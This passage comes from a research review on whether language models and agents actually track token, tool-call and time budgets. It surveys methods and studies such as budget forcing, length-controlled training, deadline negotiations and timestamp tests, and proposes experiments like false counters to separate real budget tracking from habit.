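An experimenter can also give an agent a budget and check whether the agent stays within it. Researchers have built many methods that keep language models within a budget, and they often call the results "budget-aware". But a model can stay within a budget without having any information about it, for instance because other software cuts it off. So it matters whether the information about the budget is in code outside the model, in a separate program that predicts length, in counters the model reads as it writes, in a number in its prompt, or only in its training.

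Most of these methods limit the reasoning a model writes before a single answer. Fewer studies have given budgets to agents that use tools.

### Control from outside the model

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple method in which software counts the model's reasoning tokens. When the count reaches a maximum, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software can suppress that marker and add the word "Wait" to make it continue. Forcing their model to continue raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems.

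The model does nothing to stay within this limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead stated the limit in the prompt and left the model to keep to it, it did so in only two of five evaluations. They concluded that the model could not reliably count tokens, even after they trained it to.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, used a gentler method. They trained a small network to predict, from the model's hidden states, how much reasoning remains. At the start of each paragraph, this predictor estimates, for every possible next token, how likely the model is to finish within the budget if it writes that token. The software multiplies the model's probabilities by these estimates and rescales the results.

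Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens, the model has used 600, and it would begin the next paragraph with "Wait" 60% of the time and "So" 40% of the time. The predictor estimates a 30% chance of finishing within the remaining 400 tokens after "Wait" and a 90% chance after "So". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.18 and 0.36, so the model now writes "So" two thirds of the time.

At least 75% of answers to a set of maths problems stayed within the token budget. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 10 of the 30 problems with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. It solved 5 with budget forcing at a similar length, and 11 with no budget, when it used more than twice as many tokens.

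The model never receives the budget in this method, and outside code does the subtraction. The predictor's success suggests that the hidden states carry information about the remaining need, but it is not evidence that they carry information about the remaining allowance.

### Counters inserted while the model writes

In *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the prompt states a token budget, and the software inserts eight special tokens into the model's reasoning at equal intervals, each standing for a fraction of the budget. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, one appears every 500 tokens. The researchers first trained the model on worked solutions containing these markers. They then used reinforcement learning with budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn, and finally a mixture of all four. The length part of the reward fell slowly for answers that were too short, and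 reached zero for answers 25% over budget.

The table shows how often the model finished within its budget on 500 maths problems after different amounts of reinforcement learning:

| Budgets used in training so far | Tested at 2,000 | Tested at 4,000 | Tested at 6,000 | Tested at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
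| 6,000 down to 2,000, then mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

These rates are limited evidence that the model tracks its budget. A model that ignored its budget would also comply more often under larger ones, because they are easier to meet. Training on smaller budgets raised compliance at 10,000 tokens from 85.6% to 98.6%, although the reinforcement learning never used that budget, so the model had probably learned, at least in part, to write less in general.

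There is better evidence that the counters matter. Without them, the same training gave lower accuracy and closed the gap between answer length and budget more slowly. The model trained with counters also used more of its budget than a model trained by another method, without counters, to reason briefly. Wen and colleagues have therefore shown that a model can learn to pace itself using a counter, although the software still does the counting.

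### A number in the prompt

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to match a stated token length without a token counter. Each maths problem came with the instruction "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below N. A correct answer that missed its target by 500 tokens therefore earned 0.85.

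The model's average answer length on maths problems came within about 3% of the target. This understates how far individual answers missed, because long and short answers cancel out. If the target is 1,000 tokens and half the answers have 800 and half have 1,200, the average is exactly right although every answer is 20% off. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On general reasoning tests, which the training did not cover, the average length was off by 21%, and on general knowledge questions by 41%.

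Nothing outside the model counts tokens here, so the model must produce roughly the right length by itself. It might keep a running estimate of how much it has written, or it might choose a style at the start that usually leads to about N tokens, as a person can write a short note or a long letter without counting words. Aggarwal and Welleck found that expressions of self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones, which either explanation would predict.

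The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the rewards from L1, but on only five token budgets: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. A model could meet all five by learning a separate style for each, so a test that used only those budgets would not show whether it could keep to others.

TALE, an earlier method from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han and colleagues, 2024), also puts a token budget in the prompt. Wen and colleagues, citing that paper, observe that such instructions often fail to control length reliably.

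### A budget that exists only in training

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to limit its answer length without giving the model the budget. During training, each answer loses reward in proportion to how far it exceeds a budget of B tokens. The penalty weight, λ, rises when the average answer in a batch is longer than B and falls when it is shorter. If B is 2,000 and λ is 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50% over budget, so its reward falls from 1 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

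With the token budget B set to 2,000, a small model's average length across four maths tests fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. Answers averaged 1,556 tokens on one set of mostly easier problems but 3,976 on AIME, nearly twice the budget. The researchers intended length to vary between tests, because the budget applied only to the average in training. With B set to 1,000, the averages on these two tests were 1,049 and 2,665 tokens.

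The trained model's behaviour depends on a limit that never appears in its input, so its policy is limit-sensitive. The user can't change the limit without retraining the model. One answer ran to 3,976 tokens under a budget of 2,000, which suggests that the model doesn't treat 2,000 as a limit on each answer.

### What happens when a trained model gets more room

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can unintentionally shorten reasoning, which LACONIC does deliberately. Developers usually cap the length of a model's attempts during training to save compute, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer receives no reward.

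The researchers trained three small open models on maths problems, with caps between about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. They then tested each model on 60 AIME problems, both at its training cap and with much more room, and compared it with the original model under the same test budget. They repeated every condition with three random seeds:

| Model and training cap | Accuracy change at the cap | Accuracy change at the largest budget | Average tokens at the largest budget, original model | Average tokens at the largest budget, trained model |
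|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4k | +34.8 points | −30.2 (64k) | 27,320 | 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 (64k) | 27,320 | 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 (16k) | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 (16k) | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 (16k) | 6,110 | 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 (16k) | 6,110 | 1,970 |

In all 18 runs, the trained model beat the original at the cap but fell far behind when both were allowed to write more. At the cap, the software usually cut the original off while it was still reasoning. Above it, the original kept improving, while the trained model wrote little more than before.

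The model works the same way when given 16 times as much room as its training cap. A test at the training cap alone would miss this, because there the model finishes on time and answers well with no counter or budget in its prompt, as it would if it knew its limit. The researchers varied the cap but kept the starting model and the problems the same, so the difference can be attributed to the cap. The study is the clearest case so far of a learned habit that could be mistaken for knowledge of a limit.

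The habit looks more like a general tendency to reason briefly than a stored number. The Qwen model trained with the 4k cap (4,096 tokens) averaged nearly 5,000 tokens when allowed more, so it often went past the point where training had always cut it off. Doubling the cap almost doubled the length of Gemma's and Nemotron's answers but lengthened Qwen's by only a quarter. The length also depended on the task. Qwen trained with the 8k cap averaged 6,220 tokens on AIME, 4,560 on science questions and 8,310 on programming problems.

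Training on short reasoning does not seem to be enough to lower accuracy; the loss apparently comes from examples whose reasoning breaks off in the middle. In another experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate its own correct solutions, with no reinforcement learning. One training set contained solutions that had ended naturally within about 4,000 tokens. For the other, the researchers cut longer reasoning off at that length, made the model answer immediately and kept the cases where the answer was right. With a 64k test budget, training on the natural solutions raised accuracy by 4.3 points, while training on the cut ones lowered it by 38.4 points.

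Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Accuracy at 64k fell by 22.3 points after training with an 8k cap on problems where the original model hit the cap 79% of the time. It fell by only 6.8 points after training with the same cap on easier problems, where the original model hit it 24% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the trained model was stopping too soon. They removed the end of its reasoning and added "Wait", up to four times. This produced about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem but no gain in accuracy at the largest budget. They take this as a sign that training had compressed the reasoning itself, which may be right. But even after four prompts to continue, the model had written only about 7,500 tokens, compared with the original's 27,000, so the test doesn't show whether a much longer continuation would have helped.

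Zavidnyi and colleagues say that their measurements can't determine whether a model represents the cap or has only shifted towards shorter answers. A model that had learned a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens, with nothing in its input to correct it, might behave in much the same way. But the earlier comparison of agents with constant caution showed that behaviour can vary with the training limit even if the model has learned no such figure. The models in this study were also small, with four to five billion active parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

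### Stating a budget of 4k or 16k

If a trained model keeps to a limit it can't see, perhaps an ordinary model would keep to one that it can. In the same study, the researchers inserted a sentence at the start of Qwen's reasoning telling it that it had a reasoning budget of 4k or 16k tokens. The software actually allowed 64k in every case. They tested the original model and two new versions, each trained with one of the two sentences in place:

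| Model | Stated budget | Average tokens without the sentence | Average tokens with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4k | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Original | 16k | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Trained with the 4k sentence | 4k | 5,600 | 2,500 | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained with the 16k sentence | 16k | 10,600 | 9,300 | 65.0% | 59.4% |

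The original model did not treat either budget as a hard limit. When told it had 4k tokens, it wrote nearly six times as many. It shortened its reasoning by about 14% under both budgets, so it seems to have responded to the mention of a budget rather than its size. An experimenter who had tested only the 16k budget might have concluded that the model had some awareness of its limit.

The two trained versions responded more, especially the one trained with the 4k sentence. But the researchers trained each version with only one number and tested it with the same one, so it may have responded to the familiar sentence without using the number. Swapping the two sentences would help check this, because a model that uses the number should write more when the 4k sentence is replaced with the 16k one.

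One passage in the paper implies that the software also cut the trained versions off at their stated budgets during testing, but others say that every run had 64k available. Such a cutoff would account for some of the drop in length and accuracy. This ambiguity doesn't affect the original model's results.

### Tool-call budgets

Tool calls are easier for an agent to count than tokens, since it can see every call in its transcript. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. They gave each tool its own budget and ended the run when either ran out. Some of the agents had a "Budget Tracker", which reported after every step how many calls they had used and had left for each tool.

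With 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. Several of these gains are within the variation between runs, but nine out of nine would be unlikely if the tracker did nothing. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set, BrowseComp, show how the budget affected use:

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
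|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The researchers emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 calls matched the ordinary agent with 100, at about two thirds of the cost. Comparing the two agents with 10 calls each is a fairer test of awareness. In that comparison, the tracker improved accuracy by 2.5 points and raised spending by about 30%, so it evidently led the agent to use more of its budget.

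The numbers may not be the reason, because the tracker also begins with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, and each update includes an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. That instruction alone might make an agent search more carefully. Two extra conditions would separate these explanations, one with only the advice and one with only the numbers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues built a larger system, BATS, around the same tracker. It keeps a checklist of clues, and each time the agent proposes an answer, it uses the evidence and the remaining budget to decide whether to continue, change direction or stop. Much of the budget planning is therefore written into the agent's instructions.

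### Budgets in seconds and costs without a cap

*Timely Machine*, published in January 2026, sets budgets in seconds. It first measures a model's average time per round, including the time tools take, and then multiplies that average to get the budget. If a round of writing and running a machine-learning program takes 90 seconds, a five-round budget is 450 seconds. On ordinary reasoning problems, the model gets a timer tool and must call it to avoid running out of time.

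If an agent's prompt gives it 450 seconds and its timer reads 90 seconds after the first round, it can work out that it has time for about four more rounds. Without the timer, it can't convert the budget into rounds. Comparing runs with and without the timer at the same budget therefore measures how well the agent uses a clock. The ratio of the budget to the time per round also has to vary between tests, because an agent that always stopped after five rounds would finish this one on time.

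*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) penalizes agents for using resources but sets no limit on use. In its simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can name a box at once or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the prize by a factor γ, which is less than 1. The best rule is to name a box as soon as the probability that it holds the prize exceeds γ. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent should name the first box when γ is 0.5, but check it first when γ is 0.8.

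Every agent in the study knew the cost of checking, but only some also received the probabilities. Qwen3-8B followed the best rule in 94% of cases with the probabilities and 23% without them. So an agent that doesn't respond to a cost may know the cost but lack the other figure it needs for the decision.

The study also shows that stating a cost and varying it in training is not always enough to make an agent take it into account. Agents had to read a data file of uncertain format, and could either test the format first or run their code and see whether it worked. The prompt stated the cost of each action, and the relative cost varied widely in both training and the tests. After reinforcement learning, the agent still never ran code without testing the format first, whatever the costs. An agent that received estimated probabilities for the file formats did adapt to the costs, and earned 3.5%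 more reward.

### Separating adherence from habit

A compliance rate can't distinguish an agent that follows its budget from one that always works briefly. A plot of how much the agent uses against how much it may use can. Three invented agents, each working on the same task, illustrate the difference:

| Stated budget | Habitual agent | Agent that fills its budget | Agent that needs 3,000 tokens |
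|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 950 | 950 |
| 4,000 | 900 | 3,800 | 3,000 |
| 16,000 | 900 | 15,200 | 3,000 |

All three agents stay within budget every time, but only the last two adjust their token use to it. Between budgets of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, the third agent's use looks as fixed as the first's, because it has no use for more. The test therefore needs tasks hard enough to benefit from a larger budget, and budgets small enough to restrict the agent. The plot should show individual runs, because L1's error averaged 3% despite much larger misses in both directions. It should also compare runs of the same tasks, because harder tasks take more tokens whatever the budget.

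The experimenter should also vary the stated budget while keeping the enforced one fixed. In the BrowseComp results, the agent without a tracker searched more when it was allowed 30 calls instead of 10. Some of that rise must come from the harness, which ended the runs with the smaller budget at the tenth call. Zavidnyi and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing the original model 64k tokens whatever budget the prompt stated, so a cutoff does not explain why its output lengths were identical under stated budgets of 4k and 16k.

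A model can rely less on memorised styles when it is tested on budgets outside its training range. Aggarwal and Welleck tested budgets of 512 to 3,600 tokens, all within their training range of 100 to 4,000. Wen and colleagues tested budgets of 500 to 10,000 tokens, a wider range than the 2,000 to 6,000 used in their reinforcement learning. But their earlier training on worked solutions had included answers from under 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, so these lengths were largely familiar to the model. When training budgets are as widely spaced as HyperCLOVA's, even a value between them, such as 12,000, would be a useful test. Success at unfamiliar budgets is more informative than failure, because a model trained only on short reasoning may understand a budget of 50,000 tokens but be unable to use it.

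Stating a budget in unfamiliar ways tests whether the agent understands it or only recognises a phrase. An experimenter could express 2,000 tokens as "half of 4,000 tokens", as about five pages of text, or as 0.2 cents at a price of one dollar per million tokens. An agent that understands all three should use about the same number of tokens each time. If it doesn't, it may have got the conversion wrong, so the experimenter should ask for the conversion in a separate session.

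A budget stated in reasoning steps instead of tokens can fail to control token use. Muennighoff and colleagues gave their model a maximum number of steps, each supposed to be about 100 tokens long. The model wrote a few long steps when the maximum was low and many short ones when it was high, so the total number of tokens hardly changed.

A test that changes the budget during a run is harder to pass just by choosing a style at the start. Suppose an agent has a budget of 4,000 tokens and has used 1,500 when a message tells it that the total is now 3,000. If it counts the tokens it has already used, it should finish near 3,000. If it ignores the message, it will finish near 4,000, and if it treats the new total as 3,000 more tokens, it will finish near 4,500. In a control group, the message should restate the original 4,000, because the interruption alone might make an agent wrap up. Raising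 the budget in some runs would also help identify agents that respond to every message about budgets by writing less.

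## Telling a tracked limit from a reaction to a cue

When an agent reads that its budget has changed, it may respond to the new figure or just to the mention of a budget. To find out which, an experimenter can keep the real limit fixed and change only the information the agent gets about it. If the agent then behaves differently, the information must be the reason.

Some experiments change the limit and the cue together. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), models played games that kept running while they thought, and speeding up a game also sped up the clock on display. GPT-6.1-sol scored lower in all six types of game when the game kept running than when it paused while the model thought. But a slow model does worse in a game that keeps running whether or not it reads the clock, so these scores can't show whether the model tracked time.

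### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar separated tracking a limit from reacting to a cue. Two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They have to settle seven issues, such as salary, start date and location, and each has a private table showing how many points every option is worth to it. Some deals are good for both. At each turn, an agent writes a message and can make a proposal, accept the other side's latest proposal, or leave and take an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

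The pair has 240, 300 or 360 seconds in total, and neither agent has a clock. The software deducts the time the models take to write, plus a speaking delay of 150 words a minute, so a 100-word message takes up another 40 seconds. The prompt tells both agents about this delay, which makes elapsed time much easier to estimate than in most agent runs. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told only the total time, its negotiations averaged 627 words, or about 251 seconds of speech, against an average deadline of 300 seconds. An agent could have inferred from a rough word count that time was running out.

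In the basic condition, the prompt states the deadline once. In the countdown condition, each message from the other side also begins with a line such as "(137 seconds left)". The table shows how often GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 100 negotiations per cell:

| Deadline | Stated once | Countdown at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
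| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown results show that the deadlines were long enough for agents to reach deals. For the same deadline and payoff, the odds of accepting an offer were about six times as high with the countdown. The offers were worth almost the same to the two sides with and without the countdown, so their value doesn't explain the difference.

A longer deadline gives any pair more chances to agree, so the rise from 0% to 11% without a countdown is not evidence that the agents adapted to the deadline.

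To check whether the agents were simply bad at closing a deal in a few messages, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the deadline with a limit of five to nine turns, and 98% to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal. Under the deadline the agents had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they'd usually had enough turns. Turn limits also differ from deadlines in that an agent can count turns in its transcript, and a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one.

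Not knowing how many seconds were left can't be the agents' whole problem. In the urgency condition, a fixed line without numbers, "(Deadline approaching--act with urgency.)", replaced the countdown, and the agents closed even more deals than with the countdown. The difference was statistically significant at 360 seconds and across all deadlines. The line was misleading at first because it appeared from the first reply onwards, when most of the time remained, so an agent that tracked the time well would have had reason to discount it.

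### Repeating the deadline and asking for an estimate

The agents might also have lost sight of a deadline that they read only once, or been able to track time but not done so without being asked. Sehgal and colleagues tested these explanations in May 2026 on three models. In one condition, every turn after the opening one began with a reminder of the total time, but not of the time left. In the other, the prompt told the agents to estimate the number of words so far, divide by 2.5 to get the elapsed seconds, subtract that from the total and choose a strategy accordingly. Each percentage in the table comes from 300 negotiations:

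| Model | Addition | Deadline stated once | With the addition | With the countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instruction to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
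| GPT-5-mini | Instruction to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total helped two of the models a little but did not help GPT-5-mini. Forgetting the deadline may therefore explain part of the problem for some models, but the countdown worked much better in every case.

The instruction to track time affected the models very differently. It helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, although it gave the model no new information about the time. GPT-4.1 gained about half as much from it as from the countdown. GPT-5-mini's small drop in the table could be chance, but the instruction clearly hurt it in a further test without the speaking delay. In that test, GPT-5-mini closed 95% to 98% of deals when the prompt only stated the deadline, and 21%, 52% and 60% at the three deadlines when the prompt also told it to track time.

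Sehgal and colleagues don't know why the instruction hurt this model. The extra calculation may have taken up time. The formula also leaves out the time the models spend thinking and writing. In the original experiment, GPT-5-mini's negotiations averaged 378 words, or about 151 seconds of speech, so even a perfect word count would have accounted for only half of an average deadline. This omission can't explain the harm in the version without a speaking delay, but it may be why the instruction didn't help in the main test.

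### What a gain from a cue can prove

Sehgal and colleagues reasoned that a countdown should make little difference to agents that already track time. The jump from 4% to 32% with a countdown could mean that the agents had failed to track it, or that they had a decent estimate but gave it no weight until the countdown reminded them of the deadline just before each decision. GPT-5.1-chat-latest already had enough information to do better without a countdown, since it did so when instructed to work out the time.

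The urgency condition shows that an agent can appear to be aware of a deadline without knowing how much time is left. The agents settled before their time ran out, but they could have done this by becoming more willing to accept offers whenever they read the word "urgency".

An agent that does no better with a countdown isn't necessarily tracking time either. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, closed 31.3% of deals without the countdown and 31.7% with it. This small model may have ignored the countdown. The combined value of its final offers to both sides was also less than half that of GPT-5.1-chat-latest's, which suggests that it was settling for poor deals rather than pacing itself well.

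The countdown raised the rate of deals in most of the ten model configurations tested, but the increase was statistically significant in only five. Some of the others made too few deals for an effect to show up easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, for example, made none in either condition, so its deal rate can't indicate whether it was tracking the time. The same floor effect limits the results from a second, harder negotiation, where the countdown raised the rate from 0% to between 3% and 5% at the longer deadlines.

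Slow reasoning causes a similar problem. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each message and sent about 2.5 messages per negotiation. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens and sent two messages. These models may have failed because they had too few turns to bargain, however well they understood the deadline.

The models may also have changed. OpenAI can change which version the name "GPT-5.1-chat-latest" refers to, and the model's result with the countdown fell from 32% in November 2025 to about 23% in May 2026. For Qwen3-8B, the original provider stopped serving the model, and a replacement didn't reproduce the earlier results. Sehgal and colleagues therefore compared each new condition only with runs from the same period, which makes sense for any test of this kind on a hosted model.

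### Comparing a budget with an irrelevant sentence

An added sentence about a limit might help just because it is an added sentence. To test this, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, used a placebo. Their agent, based on an open model called qwen3-coder-30B, had to repair 136 faulty programs, each four times. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some prompts stated this budget, and others contained a sentence of similar length about the task being part of a batch of evaluations:

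| Added sentence | Cap of 1,532 tokens enforced | Runs that repaired the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| Budget | No | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| Irrelevant | Yes | 60.7% |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% |

Under the enforced cap, stating the budget helped no more than adding an irrelevant sentence. Compared with no added sentence, the success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher with the stated budget and 7.2 points higher with the irrelevant sentence. Replacing the single statement with a countdown also did no better than adding an irrelevant line at each turn, with 58.0% of runs succeeding compared with 58.7%.

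The agents also didn't treat the stated budget of 1,532 tokens as a limit. When it wasn't enforced, 121 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Without the sentence stating the budget, 136 runs did.

This doesn't show that agents can't use a budget. The agent had little to plan, because it had only two attempts and had to write a complete program in each. Nabi and colleagues also tried only one irrelevant sentence, and its mention of evaluations could itself have affected the agent. But their results show why the negotiation experiment would benefit from a placebo. Adding a neutral line at every turn would show how much of the gain from the countdown comes from having any extra line there.

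### Timestamps that agents don't act on

An agent can have the information it needs and still not use it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to the properties of planets. In each conversation, an agent has already looked something up, and the user later asks a question that depends on it. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. It should look up a share price again after three hours, but it can reuse the radius of the Earth.

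The researchers made three versions of each conversation, which differed only in how much time passed before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly agreed on whether the agent should call the tool. They then tested 18 models with and without a timestamp on every message.

The score is the average of how often the model calls the tool when people would and how often it answers directly when people would. A model that calls the tool in 70% of the cases where people would, and in 60% of the cases where people would answer directly, scores (70% + 40%) / 2 = 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

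The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with them. Most models called the tool more often with timestamps, whether or not people wanted a new lookup. Like the urgency line, the timestamps seem to have triggered a general tendency, in this case to look things up again.

Difficulty with dates and subtraction doesn't explain this. When each message also stated how much time had passed, most models did no better and a few improved by at most four points. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases, so they seem to have seldom considered the timestamps.

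The models may have relied on the length of the conversation rather than on elapsed time. Cheng and colleagues found that the models called tools more often in conversations with more turns, even among conversations with similar time gaps before the last question. A model could likewise use its position in the transcript to estimate how much of an allowance remains.

Some models could use the timestamps with help. Telling them that the environment might change and that they should be aware of the time had little effect, but detailed rules with examples considerably improved the scores of o3 and o4-mini. Training on people's choices also greatly improved five small open models on scenarios that weren't in the training data. A model that ignores a counter may therefore be able to read it but not have learned how to respond to it. However, TicToc tests whether a model recognizes that information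 is out of date, not whether it recognizes that it is about to reach a limit, and a model might respond more strongly to a deadline.

### Shorter reasoning without a limit

Agents can also appear to be saving tokens when nothing has told them to. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The prompt mentioned no limit, and the models could use up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning in both cases:

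| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

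The largest reduction, 74%, came from Gemini on science questions when an unrelated question and answer preceded the problem.

A shrinking allowance is unlikely to explain the shorter reasoning. A model that tracked its remaining allowance might write less because the plays take up part of the context window. But on an easier set of maths problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens, which are a tiny part of a modern context window, were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%.

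Most of the reduction came from less checking. On the easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner when Shakespeare preceded the problem, but it wrote 36% less after that point. The researchers then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the original problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the Shakespeare. The reasoning up to that point was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text caused the difference.

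In one of these runs, the model had no deadline but still considered changing its approach "given the time I've spent". Such a remark is therefore poor evidence that an agent is tracking a deadline.

During a long run, an agent's transcript grows as its remaining allowance shrinks. If the agent thinks less near the end, it may be saving tokens, or it may just be reacting to the length of the transcript. An experimenter can separate these explanations by adding irrelevant text to some runs and raising the limit by the same amount, so that the transcript is longer but the remaining allowance is unchanged. Comparing equally long transcripts under different limits would also help, provided the agent has some way to learn the limit.

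### Changing only the number

Most cues about limits push an agent to finish sooner, so general haste can be mistaken for planning. That mistake is less likely when the number in the cue determines what the agent should do next. *Choosing What to Observe* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for models that read forms. A "route" field shows which of two tables holds the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the model can open only a limited number of fields.

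With two reads, the model should open the route field and then the table it points to, which always gives the answer. With one read, opening the route field doesn't help, because the model has no read left to open the table and must guess, so it is right 50% of the time. If it instead opens a table at random, it has a 50% chance of finding the answer and can guess otherwise, so it is right 75% of the time. The best first read therefore depends on how many reads remain, even though the form and all the other information given to the model stay the same.

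None of the five open models switched correctly in any of 40 pairs. Two of them always opened the route field first, which looked like good planning when they had two reads and was recognizable as a habit only when they had one. GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 of its pairs. GPT-4.1 did so in 44 of 48 when it had only a text description of the form, but in none when it also had the image, so its use of the number of reads depended on how the task was presented. The open models had to answer without reasoning first, which may explain part of the gap between them and GPT-5 mini.

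GPT-5 mini evidently used the number of reads, but the prompt gave it that number, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have kept count itself.

### Giving an agent a false counter

An experimenter can test whether an agent keeps its own count by making the counter it is shown disagree with the real remaining allowance. *COOL-MC* (2026) describes a similar test on a policy trained to schedule bridge repairs with a budget refilled every four years. The policy normally receives the current year of the cycle as an input. In the test, the researchers kept this input at the same year throughout and calculated how likely the policy was to run out of money.

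For a language-model agent, the harness can simply write a false line. Suppose the prompt correctly states a limit of 200,000 tokens, but the counter adds 40,000 to the agent's real use. When the agent has used 100,000 tokens, the counter shows 140,000 used and 60,000 left. The table shows when four invented agents would start to wrap up. The last three do so when they think 20,000 tokens remain:

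| Agent | Limit 200,000, true counter | Limit 200,000, false counter | Limit 300,000, false counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops out of habit | 180,000 used | 180,000 used | 180,000 used |
| Trusts the counter | 180,000 | 140,000 | 240,000 |
| Keeps its own count | 180,000 | 180,000 | 280,000 |
| Averages its count and the counter | 180,000 | 160,000 | 260,000 |

With a true counter, all four agents look the same. With a false counter, we can pick out the agent that trusts it, but if the limit is the familiar one, an agent that keeps its own count still looks like one that stops out of habit. Using a false counter and a higher limit together lets us tell all four apart.

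The counter should misstate the agent's usage rather than its limit, because the agent can check only its usage against the transcript. The error also has to be large, because models often misjudge how many tokens their context holds, so an agent has little reason to doubt a counter that is off by 10%.

It is sensible for an agent to trust the counter, since counters are normally right. If the agent wraps up at 140,000 tokens, the displayed number evidently affects its decisions, but the agent may also have its own estimate that it ignores. Running the same task without a counter would test for that, much as removing time cues from transcripts showed how far agents had relied on them. If the agent instead says the counter doesn't match the length of its transcript, it must have some estimate to compare with the counter. It may also suspect a test and behave differently afterwards, so the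 experimenter should analyse those runs separately.

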